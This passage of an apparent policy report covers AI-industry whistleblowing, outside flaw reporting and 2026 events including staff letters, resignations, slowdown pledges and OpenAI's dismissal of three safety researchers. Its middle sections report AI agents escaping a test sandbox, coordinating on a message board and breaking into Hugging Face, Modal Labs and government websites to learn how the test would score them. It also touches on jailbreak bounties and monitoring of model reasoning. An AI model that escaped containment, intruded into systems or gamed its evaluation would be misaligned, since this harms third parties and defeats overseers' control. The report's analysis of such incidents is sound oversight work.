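| Investigations | 3 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Checks on the system itself | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Rules specific to AI safety | 10 | 9 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| Average | 5.7 | 5.6 | 5.4 | 4.7 | 1.0 |

The gaps between the top three are too small to mean much. The institute gave OpenAI zero for anonymous two-way communication, but according to OpenAI's policy, the company can use its Integrity Line to write to people who remain anonymous. Full marks for this would raise OpenAI's average to about 5.6.

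Missing information also counts as zero, so a company with a good private policy can score badly. Google's score depends heavily on survey answers that nobody outside the company can check. Google received full marks for protecting staff who responsibly go to the press, although the public cannot read the policy that supposedly protects them. AIWI helped with this part of the index, so the index does not independently confirm AIWI's findings.

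The row of near-zero scores is more informative. None of the companies showed that it regularly measures what happens to reports or has an outsider certify its reporting system. Meta earned its two points for training staff.

A separate panel of seven experts graded each company's governance more broadly, including its structure and its treatment of past whistleblowers. Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, Meta a D+ and xAI an F.

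### Do staff trust the channels?

AIWI interviewed current and former insiders and ran an anonymous survey. It reports that many insiders did not know about their company's reporting system, did not understand it or did not trust it. One person said it felt "uncomfortable to inquire" about the procedures. Another expected subtle consequences rather than dismissal. A third person said managers automatically learned who had attended whistleblowing training.

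This is the only evidence of its kind about frontier developers in either AIWI's work or the index. It is weak because AIWI does not say how many people took part, and those who talk to a whistleblowing charity may trust their employers less than their colleagues do. The companies could easily produce better evidence. The Future of Life Institute suggests an anonymous survey showing that at least 70 percent of staff agree they can raise safety concerns without fear, but it records no company that has published one.

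Written rules may matter less to staff than what they see happen to their colleagues. After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in autumn 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni warned in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak.

AIWI tells insiders to see a lawyer before they report anything serious internally. As support, it cites a figure that 95 percent of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involved people who had first reported inside their company. The figure is weak evidence of how often internal reports lead to retaliation, because most people report internally first anyway and an employer cannot punish someone for a tip it doesn't know about.

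### Lawyers and support groups

A company's lawyers represent the company, even when they sympathize with an employee. An insider who hires her own lawyer can speak in confidence, because attorney-client privilege normally prevents her employer from forcing either of them to reveal what they said. The privilege does not make the underlying facts or documents secret, and telling a lawyer about files she had no right to copy does not make the copying legitimate.

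A lawyer can work out which statute applies, review exit papers and send the SEC a tip without naming the client. But the lawyer cannot stop an employer from dismissing the client or create legal protection where there is none. Some whistleblower lawyers work for a share of any reward, so they have more reason to take a securities fraud case than one about a dangerous model where no law was broken. AIWI keeps a directory of lawyers who work for free and offers grants towards legal costs.

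AIWI runs a service called Third Opinion for insiders who are not yet sure that anything is wrong. An insider asks a question anonymously through a secure platform, and she and AIWI choose independent experts to answer it. She might ask whether it is normal to release a model after it fails a certain kind of test, without naming the model or the company. The answer could reassure her, or give her better grounds for a reasonable belief that the danger is real. But she has to leave out confidential information, which may include the details that determine how dangerous the model is. Attorney-client privilege would not usually cover the exchange.

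Psst, a nonprofit for technology workers, lets people leave information in an encrypted "digital safe" and decide later what to do with it. Its lawyers look for others with similar concerns so that several people can come forward together. This is meant to make speaking up less isolating, and it also makes it harder for an employer to dismiss the concerns as one person's grudge. The safe is less useful in an emergency, because a second person may never come forward, and depositing a company's documents may still break a confidentiality agreement.

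The Signals Network gives legal, psychological and practical support to whistleblowers who have gone to the press or are thinking about it. It warns that staying anonymous reduces the risks but does not remove them. No charity could replace the pay and shares that an engineer at a frontier developer could lose by speaking out.

### Going to journalists

A journalist can make a concern public within days and can refuse to name the source. Most American states have laws protecting journalists who refuse, but there is no federal one. An employer can still find the source in other ways, such as checking who opened a document. In February 2026, according to AIWI, insiders revealed that OpenAI's security team had built a special version of ChatGPT with access to staff messages, emails and documents. The team compared news stories with this material to see which employees had known the leaked information.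 Companies are entitled to investigate leaks, but software like this makes it much easier to identify a source in a small team.

AIWI found 16 cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders anonymously told journalists about an AI company. Six concerned OpenAI and five xAI. In another case, a leaked Meta document of about 200 pages showed that the company's rules allowed chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Reporters could quote the document without relying on the leaker's opinion of it. After the leak, 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies, and the Senate opened an investigation.

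AIWI also studied six people who spoke under their own names, and found that every case led to some change at the company. This does not show that whistleblowing usually works, because AIWI chose the 22 cases from more than 70, and successful whistleblowers are easier to find than people nobody listened to. Whistleblowers can also lose financially even when they succeed. Lukasz Krupski reported safety problems at Tesla and won two legal cases, but he received only about £10,000 and was still unemployed when AIWI published his story.

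### Outside researchers who find flaws

AI companies can close the accounts of outside researchers who test their products. Their terms of service commonly forbid users from bypassing a product's safeguards, which safety testers may need to do. The image-generation company Midjourney suspended the artist Reid Southen's account after he showed that its generator could reproduce scenes from films.

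In March 2024 Shayne Longpre of MIT and colleagues proposed a "safe harbour" for people who test AI models. Companies would promise not to sue these people or suspend their accounts if they acted in good faith and followed agreed rules, such as protecting users' privacy and reporting a flaw before publishing it. More than 350 researchers, lawyers and others signed a letter in support.

The difficulty is that a researcher and a criminal may type the same request for instructions to make a poison. Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or other independent bodies could vouch for researchers beforehand, and that companies could let suspended researchers appeal. This would probably work better for academics than for an independent artist like Southen. OpenAI responded to an early draft by extending its legal protection for security researchers to academic work on model safety.

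*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and more than 30 co-authors, argued that software companies had much better ways of handling security bugs than AI companies had of handling flaws in their models. It called for legal protection and a standard report form that recorded the model's version, the steps needed to reproduce the problem and the people it might harm. It also called for a central body to pass each report to every company the problem might affect.

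A central body would be useful because the same trick often works on several companies' models. In 2023 researchers found that when they asked ChatGPT to repeat a word forever, it eventually printed parts of its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing. Without a central body, a researcher has to guess which other companies to warn. But sharing reports more widely also gives more people a chance to leak a dangerous method before developers have blocked it.

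By 2026 some AI companies had invited outsiders to report flaws in their systems. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, Anthropic invites security researchers to report vulnerabilities. It also pays "bug bounties" for some flaws in its safety filters and gives users an email address for reporting other ways around its safeguards. Meta's bounties cover some catastrophic risks. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person who could defeat its biological safeguards with a single reusable prompt, but participants had to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

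Bounties give outsiders a reason to look for flaws, but the company decides which flaws count and sometimes whether anyone may publish them. They suit finding a jailbreak better than a broad audit like *Gender Shades*. No bounty might cover an independent researcher who attempted a similar audit of a frontier model, and thorough testing might break the terms of her account. Evaluators under contract can get much deeper access, on terms they negotiate with the developer.

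## Resignations, staff letters and calls for a slowdown, January to September 2026

Some of the insiders who drew the most attention in 2026 objected to a single product, while others thought the whole industry was moving too fast. Generally, they had no secret documents and accused nobody of breaking the law. By then OpenAI and Anthropic had published policies for hearing such concerns internally, but the best-known objectors raised theirs publicly.

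### Departures in January and February

In October 2025 Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would get an "adult mode" for sexual conversations. TechSpot reported that Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president of product policy, opposed it. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, she doubted that OpenAI could keep the material away from teenagers or reliably block content that exploited children.

OpenAI dismissed her in early January 2026, after a leave of absence, and told her the reason was sexual discrimination against a male colleague. In a statement carried by The Currency, she called the allegation "absolutely false". OpenAI said she had made valuable contributions and that her departure was unrelated to the concerns she had raised. Landymore, in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”*, called the dismissal "shady", but the timing alone cannot show which account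 is true. If she sued in California, her concern about child exploitation would help her more than her objection to adult mode, because exploiting children is illegal and sexual chat between adults is not.

Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had worked at OpenAI for two years, resigned in February as the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. She wrote in the *New York Times* that people had told the chatbot about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs because they thought it had no hidden motive. She expected OpenAI to come under growing pressure, as Facebook had, to exploit what users had told it, though she did not consider advertising wrong in itself. OpenAI had promised that advertisements would not influence ChatGPT's answers and that advertisers would not see users' conversations. Those promises do not fully address her concern, because she predicted that the company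 would eventually weaken them.

Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic the same week. According to Landymore, in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, he had led its Safeguards Research Team, where he studied why chatbots flatter their users and developed defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism. In his resignation letter, Sharma wrote that the world was "in peril" from several connected crises, of which AI was only one. He said he had often seen how hard it was for people to act on their values, at work and elsewhere, but he did not name a decision by Anthropic that he thought was wrong, so there was no specific claim for readers to check or the company to answer.

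### The Hugging Face break-in

In July OpenAI tested how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, using a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep a model away from the internet. Two models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model, escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the test answers. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own and told the police. OpenAI connected the intrusion with its test only days later.

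OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July. The models had also entered the systems of a second company, Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause training. About a week later Anthropic disclosed that its own models had reached real computer systems during tests. Several outside experts told Fortune that OpenAI's models might have crossed the "critical" threshold in the company's safety policy. OpenAI had promised to stop development at that threshold until it had better controls. It did not confirm that the models had crossed it.

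Nobody was hurt, and the financial damage was small. The break-in is weak evidence that AI will cause a catastrophe. But the victim noticed the attack before OpenAI did, which is strong evidence that OpenAI was not watching its tests closely enough.

Some OpenAI staff had apparently complained about this. According to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the *New York Times* reported on 29 September that executives had dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing to keep releases on schedule. An investigator with access to OpenAI's records could check this by comparing the warnings, the executives' replies and the release dates. SB 53 might have protected a safety tester who took such a warning to California's attorney general, because the dangers it lists include a model escaping its developer's control. But the tester would have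 needed reasonable cause to believe that an escape could cause harm on the scale the law defines as catastrophic.

### The July staff letter

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that AI companies believed they might be close to automating AI research. If AI systems began to design their own successors (recursive self-improvement), progress might become too fast for people to understand or control. The signatories said that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone, and that nobody had the tools to slow everyone down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools.

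Unlike the 2023 pause letter, theirs did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Nolan that the signatories he had spoken to wanted to be able to slow down later, with an outside body checking that everyone complied, but did not want a pause.

The number of signatures rose from 1,171 to 1,324 within days. Willison (2026) noted that Ilya Sutskever, who now runs Safe Superintelligence, had signed. Other signatories included Dario Amodei, several of his Anthropic co-founders, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety. Joshua Achiam also signed, although in 2024 he had called the last of the right-to-warn letter's four demands "obviously crazy".

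An early count, quoted by thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, compared the signatures with staff numbers from LinkedIn:

| Company | Signatures by 28 July | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

Google's share is lower than the roughly 5 percent of its staff who signed the Project Maven letter in 2018, but the percentages are not directly comparable because the earlier one covered the whole company and this one covers a workforce of about 10,000. Signing was also riskier in 2018, when signatories were opposing their managers, than in 2026, when an Anthropic employee who signed was joining her chief executive. Few of the 2026 signatories probably feared dismissal, so their signatures are better evidence of what they believed than of how much they would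 risk for it.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the request. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), Altman said that OpenAI researchers had helped shape the letter and that governments, not a single company, should decide when to slow down. Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately reply, according to ABC13 Houston's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

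Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, the watchdog group that had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, thought such agreement among bitter rivals was a warning to take seriously. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about human extinction, found the letter too soft. He wrote that experts disagreed over whether AI's chance of destroying civilisation was 2 to 20 percent or above 90 percent. He argued that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, it would close immediately, and nobody would begin a statement by praising the better commutes it might bring.

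Soares is right that the wording hid a great deal. A signatory could have been worried about hacking or about extinction, and could have wanted to slow down next month or never. The vagueness also explains how the organisers got so many senior people to sign, since companies could endorse the letter without changing their plans. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that on 28 August OpenAI began training a model much more powerful than any it had released.

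### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, 27, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic after three years of pretraining research there and at OpenAI. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people.

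Coxon thought that OpenAI's staff had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", and that Anthropic's staff understood them but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed nobody else would behave responsibly. He also wrote that many executives and senior researchers sounded calm in the press but told him in private that they were afraid. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes his suggestion that the remedy might include a temporary ban on making models more capable. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), he also urged other AI staff to reconsider their work.

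Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on them, but not fake. Coxon also thought private companies should not decide alone whether to build such systems. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he worried about what would come next, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners".

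He was closer to a critic with inside knowledge than to a whistleblower, as Axios called him. He reported no broken rule or hidden test result. SB 53 would have given him little protection, because a pretraining researcher probably falls outside its definition of a covered employee, the law does not protect posts on social media, and he no longer had a job at Anthropic to protect.

He did give up money. He told Axios that he left Anthropic after only four months, two months before his first shares would have vested. Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, so staying two more months might have been very profitable. He kept his equity in OpenAI. Under the exit papers that OpenAI used until 2024, he might have put that equity at risk by criticising the company.

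### Why his colleagues' agreement mattered

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied within a day that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance of this at more than 10 percent in the next decade. He said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one.

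Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, also agreed, stressing that he spoke only for himself. He wrote that more senior employees tended to be more worried, and that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals. He said researchers had methods to "nudge AIs towards better behavior", but no reliable way to align them. A third Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

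After earlier departures, outsiders usually had only one person's account. When Leopold Aschenbrenner described OpenAI's security as weak in 2024, the company disputed his account and outsiders could not tell who was right. Anthropic could not plausibly call Coxon a newcomer who had misunderstood the company, because Hubinger, who led the relevant research, had confirmed his main point. Hubinger knew more about alignment than Coxon did. He also still depended on Anthropic for his salary, and he was admitting to a serious gap in its work shortly before it hoped to sell shares.

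Hubinger and Marks mostly confirmed that people at Anthropic hold these beliefs, without showing that the beliefs are right. The three men had worked at the same company and may have shared the same assumptions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent judgements would be. Hubinger's figure was not new. Nolan notes that the typical respondent in a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers gave a 10 percent chance that humans would lose control of advanced AI with disastrous results. Hubinger's statement that Anthropic had no plan was more informative, because it described the state of his own team's work.

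Coxon's first post had 169 million views by 13 September, compared with about 6 million for Jan Leike's resignation post in 2024 and 1 million for Sharma's. Paddo attributes the difference to the colleagues' replies. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet when so many others didn’t?*, Lichtenberg (2026) adds that the public had turned against the industry during 2026, largely over data centres and electricity prices. In a recent Reuters/Ipsos survey, 64 percent of respondents thought building data centres quickly was not a good thing.

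Lichtenberg also considers an explanation less flattering to readers. In what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, people find a claim more believable because they keep hearing it, and so they repeat it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is no evidence that he was more accurate than Leike or Sharma.

### The slowdown pledges

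Four days after Coxon's post, Anthropic's chief executive called for the industry to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps: 

- Each developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. 
- Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments. 
- Democratic governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. 

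Anthropic committed itself to the first step at once. Amodei wrote that slowing down "does not mean halting model training".

Altman said the same day that he agreed and would match the commitment. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed the essay but made no similar promise. Two companies had now made promises about access for evaluators, but neither had announced a limit on how fast its models could improve. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) nevertheless presented this as a global movement gaining momentum.

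The next day Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." They agreed about the danger, but Coxon wanted public institutions to decide whether anyone should build superintelligence, and raised the possibility of a ban. Amodei wanted to keep building at a safer speed, which Anthropic would set for itself until governments acted.

Within a week four paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini filed a proposed class action alleging that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Musk's company SpaceXAI had broken antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown. Competitors who agree to hold back their products may be cheating their customers, even with a good motive. The law is much more lenient when companies make similar decisions separately. Anthropic had acted alone and Altman had followed publicly within hours, so the case may depend on whether the companies had spoken beforehand.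 The claim seems weaker against Google and SpaceXAI, which promised nothing. Amodei had acknowledged in his essay that some kinds of coordination would be legally difficult without government support.

OpenAI then went further than its pledge and paused training of its most capable models. Lau and colleagues date the pause to 25 September. Three days later OpenAI announced that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns.

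Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. But Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. The Senate can skip its usual procedure only if no senator objects, so the failed attempts do not show how a majority would have voted.

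### What the resignation caused

Most of the evidence suggests that the incidents, rather than Coxon's post, set off the events of September.

| Event | Most direct cause | Coxon's likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's essay and Altman's pledge, 12 September | Faster AI progress and the Hugging Face break-in | Perhaps on the timing |
| Antitrust suit, by 19 September | The pledges | Indirect at most |
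| OpenAI's training pause | Probably its agents' intrusions into outside systems | Probably small |
| Decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra | Safety concerns about the model | Probably small |
| Statements by Cruz and Sanders | Coxon's post and the reaction to it | Large |
| Attempts to pass bills quickly | Public concern about AI | Some, but hard to separate from the incidents |

Amodei gave two reasons for his essay. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the Hugging Face break-in. He feared that a similar but more capable group of AI agents could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. He did not cite Coxon as a reason. An executive has some motive to leave out an employee who has just embarrassed him, but the earlier record supports Amodei's account.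 On 4 June, Anthropic had called for a way to coordinate a global pause. Amodei had signed the staff letter in July, and his essay's title echoed the letter's.

The essay also seems too elaborate for a reply written in four days. Anthropic would have needed to consider how to give outsiders employee-like access without exposing its secrets or its customers' data. Paddo believes the executives coordinated the launch, since four of them spoke in a single news cycle, and coordination would also have taken time. Coxon may have persuaded Amodei to publish sooner or to write more bluntly, but only the company's internal messages could show that.

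The case that the incidents mattered more than the resignations is even stronger at OpenAI. The company had already paused some training in July, seven weeks before Coxon spoke. In September it disclosed that its agents had reached American and Australian government websites without permission. OpenAI had good reason to stop even if no one had resigned.

Coxon's own contribution was mostly political. He gave politicians a short, quotable warning from someone who had just left the industry, and he prompted Hubinger and Marks to say publicly what the companies might have preferred to say more carefully. Even in politics, he was adding to earlier work. Sanders was already drafting his bill, according to paddo. The California legislature had passed two laws on AI evaluators and auditors before Coxon resigned, and Governor Newsom signed them the day after.

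### Objections and replies

President Trump called AI safety warnings a "hoax" in September. On 19 September he blamed Democrats for the growing worry about AI and data centres, and promised not to "hinder or stifle the Growth of this incredible Industry". The word "hoax" does not fit the break-in, which Hugging Face had reported to the police before OpenAI knew its own models were responsible, though Trump can reasonably argue that the benefits of rapid growth outweigh the risks. On 29 September he signed a voluntary safety accord with AI executives.

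Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, was quoted as calling Coxon's posts "outlandish", but Paddo could not find an original source, so Huang may never have said it. His better-documented view, from July, is that openly available models help American developers and give defenders more tools against hackers. He and Mark Zuckerberg worry about a few companies controlling powerful AI, and a badly designed slowdown could make that more likely. Nvidia would also lose sales if its customers trained fewer large models.

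Others worried about China, whose open-weight models were closing the gap with American ones. A slowdown by American companies alone might give China the lead without making anyone safer. The staff letter's signatories accepted this, so they asked for an international effort. They did not explain how the United States could persuade China to join one or verify that it had.

Some critics suspected that campaigners had organised Coxon's departure. Eighteen minutes before his first post, the *Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive article quoting him, and three AI policy accounts shared the post within 15 minutes. Critics also alleged links between Coxon and fellowships paid for by AI safety funders. Paddo found this evidence thin, although he noted that nobody had answered it. The timing shows that Coxon prepared the announcement with a newspaper, which is common. If he had received money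 from campaigners, he should have said so, but that money would not change what Hubinger and Marks wrote.

Critics also objected to what Coxon chose to do. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic’s Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026) argued that he might have done more good by staying and raising his concerns internally. But a researcher four months into a job probably had little influence over Anthropic's strategy, and the later report about ignored warnings at OpenAI suggests that staying does not guarantee being heard. Fortune (2026) complained that such posts leave the public anxious and unsure what to do. That is a fair criticism of most of what Coxon wrote, although he did mention a temporary ban.

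The computer scientist and author Cal Newport was more troubled by the people who stayed, and in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* he called Hubinger's reply more shocking than the resignation. Anyone who thinks their employer's product has a one in ten chance of killing everybody needs a good reason to keep working on it. Hubinger's reason is presumably that his research lowers the risk and that Anthropic would carry on without him. Coxon had attributed the same reasoning to the company as a whole and found it inadequate.

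The oldest suspicion about these warnings, already familiar in 2023, is that they serve the companies. According to the Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), sceptics have seen them as an attempt to make the products seem all-powerful. Amodei gave the suspicion some support by writing that a coordinated slowdown would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". His company was near the top of the field, and a limit on everyone's progress would tend to keep it there.

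Coxon answered that his post was "not a marketing stunt" and that he no longer stood to gain from a higher valuation for Anthropic. He still had a stake in OpenAI, but the ban he suggested would probably reduce its value. The charge of marketing fits the executives better than him, since they can benefit from looking responsible while they keep selling. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a law with speed limits on self-improving AI, but he still called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

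## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers and the dispute over outside access, autumn 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to let outside evaluators work much more closely with their systems. Lau and colleagues call Anthropic's offer "embedded access", and Sam Altman called "employee-like access" for evaluators "a great idea", according to Koch's *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026).

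Those words could describe very different arrangements. An employee can search old messages, ask a colleague why a test failed and hear about problems that nobody has written up, while an evaluator who gets only a password for an unreleased model can do none of this. The value of the promise therefore depends largely on whether the company's staff can talk to the evaluator.

On 29 September the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord on AI safety with President Trump. They promised internal controls, dedicated oversight teams, independent external auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. Trump called the accord "morally binding", which implies that nobody could sue a company for ignoring it. Two days later the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, including one who had been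 its technical contact with an outside evaluator.

### How METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in

The evaluator was METR, the nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in that summer after its models escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms in unusual detail. On 29 July the two sides agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the design of the test had contributed. OpenAI asked METR to add the last question.

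Many other questions were off limits to METR, including whether the models had misbehaved elsewhere, how training had produced the behaviour, how far the agents had got into OpenAI's own systems and whether OpenAI had handled the incident well.

Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. On the first two visits they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out that this selection was incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back. It then supplied 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used an improvised message board to coordinate the attack, including some transcripts the investigators already had. It also gave them more than 70,000 messages and files from the board.

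To check whether much was still missing, the investigators then picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection had written well over 95 percent of the messages. The wider data led them to expand and revise their report substantially. They found that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test would score them, rather than to steal the answers.

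METR also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers "in some depth". It could not search OpenAI's systems itself or run the main model involved, which OpenAI had shut down and closed to its own researchers as well. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to delegate most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They warned that the model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about.

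METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, except a general description of the scope and terms. METR wrote that any removal important to its conclusions was marked in the text. It also admitted that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had influenced some of its drafting decisions, though it stood by its findings.

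Some readers of the version on LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, thought the terms were far too restrictive. One commenter argued that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI could edit it and could refuse to invite METR again. The commenter was right that METR's access depended on OpenAI's goodwill, but the objection goes too far, since METR got OpenAI to widen the data it provided and published a detailed account of an embarrassing failure. Another commenter wanted an investigation of all the other times agents had broken into OpenAI's own systems.

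METR wants more access in future cases. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks investigators should be able to run every model involved, recreate the incident, interview staff and search the training data.

### The dismissals

The researchers were Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The *Journal* reported that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to Sinkewicz's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (2026). OpenAI said its investigation had confirmed that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026).

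Korbak was METR's technical contact in the Hugging Face investigation, which Balesni had also worked on. Wang, who had led a team at Britain's AI Security Institute, helped run OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough to use. The three say she coined the term "pacing", which the organisers of the July staff letter used in its title.

Korbak and Balesni both worked on keeping models' reasoning readable. Current models usually write out their reasoning before they act, and a person or another program can check it for signs of trouble. METR relied on this reasoning to work out why the agents had attacked Hugging Face. A model that did more of its thinking in internal numbers and less in words would be much harder to investigate.

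On 1 September *The Information* had published an article about a secret technique behind OpenAI's Astra model and the security concerns it raised. In written questions dated 9 September, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked how technical changes to Astra would affect oversight of OpenAI's agents, and why OpenAI had released a model it acknowledged was harder to monitor. OpenAI thus had a recent, damaging leak to worry about when it investigated the three researchers.

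On 8 October Korbak and colleagues published a letter to OpenAI's safety committees and its Mission Advisory Council. They denied being the source for the article in *The Information* and said they did not know who was. They wrote that they had no motive, because the article had undermined their own efforts to get several companies to limit models that nobody can monitor. They also posted separate accounts on X, which the table combines with the letter.

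| | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's answer | Records that could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow the policies of the time | His messages to METR and the rules in force when he sent them |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | Directors and executives knew about his work, and he removed sensitive details before sharing anything | The material he shared and his managers' replies |
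| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her the access for recruiting. She had asked for its removal, opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes | Her requests to the IT department and the email system's logs |

Korbak said OpenAI had given him this reason in a meeting but not in writing. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out of the building, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

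OpenAI answered in an internal memo and a public statement. In the memo, a research leader praised the three researchers' work and said the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". In the statement, OpenAI accused them of a "significant breach of trust" and said they had broken "clear policies". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not directly answer when TechCrunch asked which policies it meant.

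### Weighing the two accounts

The two sides agree on more than is apparent from their public argument. Wang says she opened a sensitive email, and Korbak and Balesni say they shared information with outsiders. OpenAI says it supports outside auditors and wants to keep its models' reasoning readable. They disagree about whether any of the three broke a rule and whether the rules were clear enough to follow.

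OpenAI's explanations are hard to reconcile. It told TechCrunch that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator, which suggests that such sharing was part of the complaint. But Forlini reports that OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident when it spoke to Fortune. If Korbak's account of his meeting is accurate, METR was the main reason for his dismissal.

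The researchers' accounts also differ in emphasis. Huo (2026), in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, reports them as saying that OpenAI punished them for being outspoken. Balesni said this in effect when he wrote that he believed OpenAI had fired them for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). In their joint letter, the researchers were more cautious, writing that the company's norms seemed to be changing and that their former colleagues no longer knew what was allowed.

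OpenAI seems more likely to have dismissed the three researchers because it was alarmed by leaks and trying to tighten control of its secrets than to punish them for speaking out. Punishment is possible, since all three had posted on X in September about safety or slowing down. But hundreds of OpenAI employees had signed the July letter, which the company endorsed, and it would have been odd to single out three people for an opinion so many of their colleagues held. Dismissing them over leaks would still be bad for safety if OpenAI treated the conversations an audit needs as leaks.

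Wang's case fits neither explanation well. If she has told the whole story, OpenAI dismissed her for a mistake that she reported at once and that its own IT department had made possible. That would be remarkably harsh, so OpenAI may have had other evidence against her or another motive. The researchers also mention rumours about "a shared board-level memo", which they say OpenAI never raised with them.

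Koch of AIWI and his co-authors accused OpenAI of promising to share information with evaluators and then firing people for allegedly doing so. The accusation is fair only if the three researchers shared what OpenAI had agreed to share. Outsiders cannot judge that without seeing the material or the rules, and on 11 October Bot Mutiny reported no outside review of either side's account.

### Which laws might protect them

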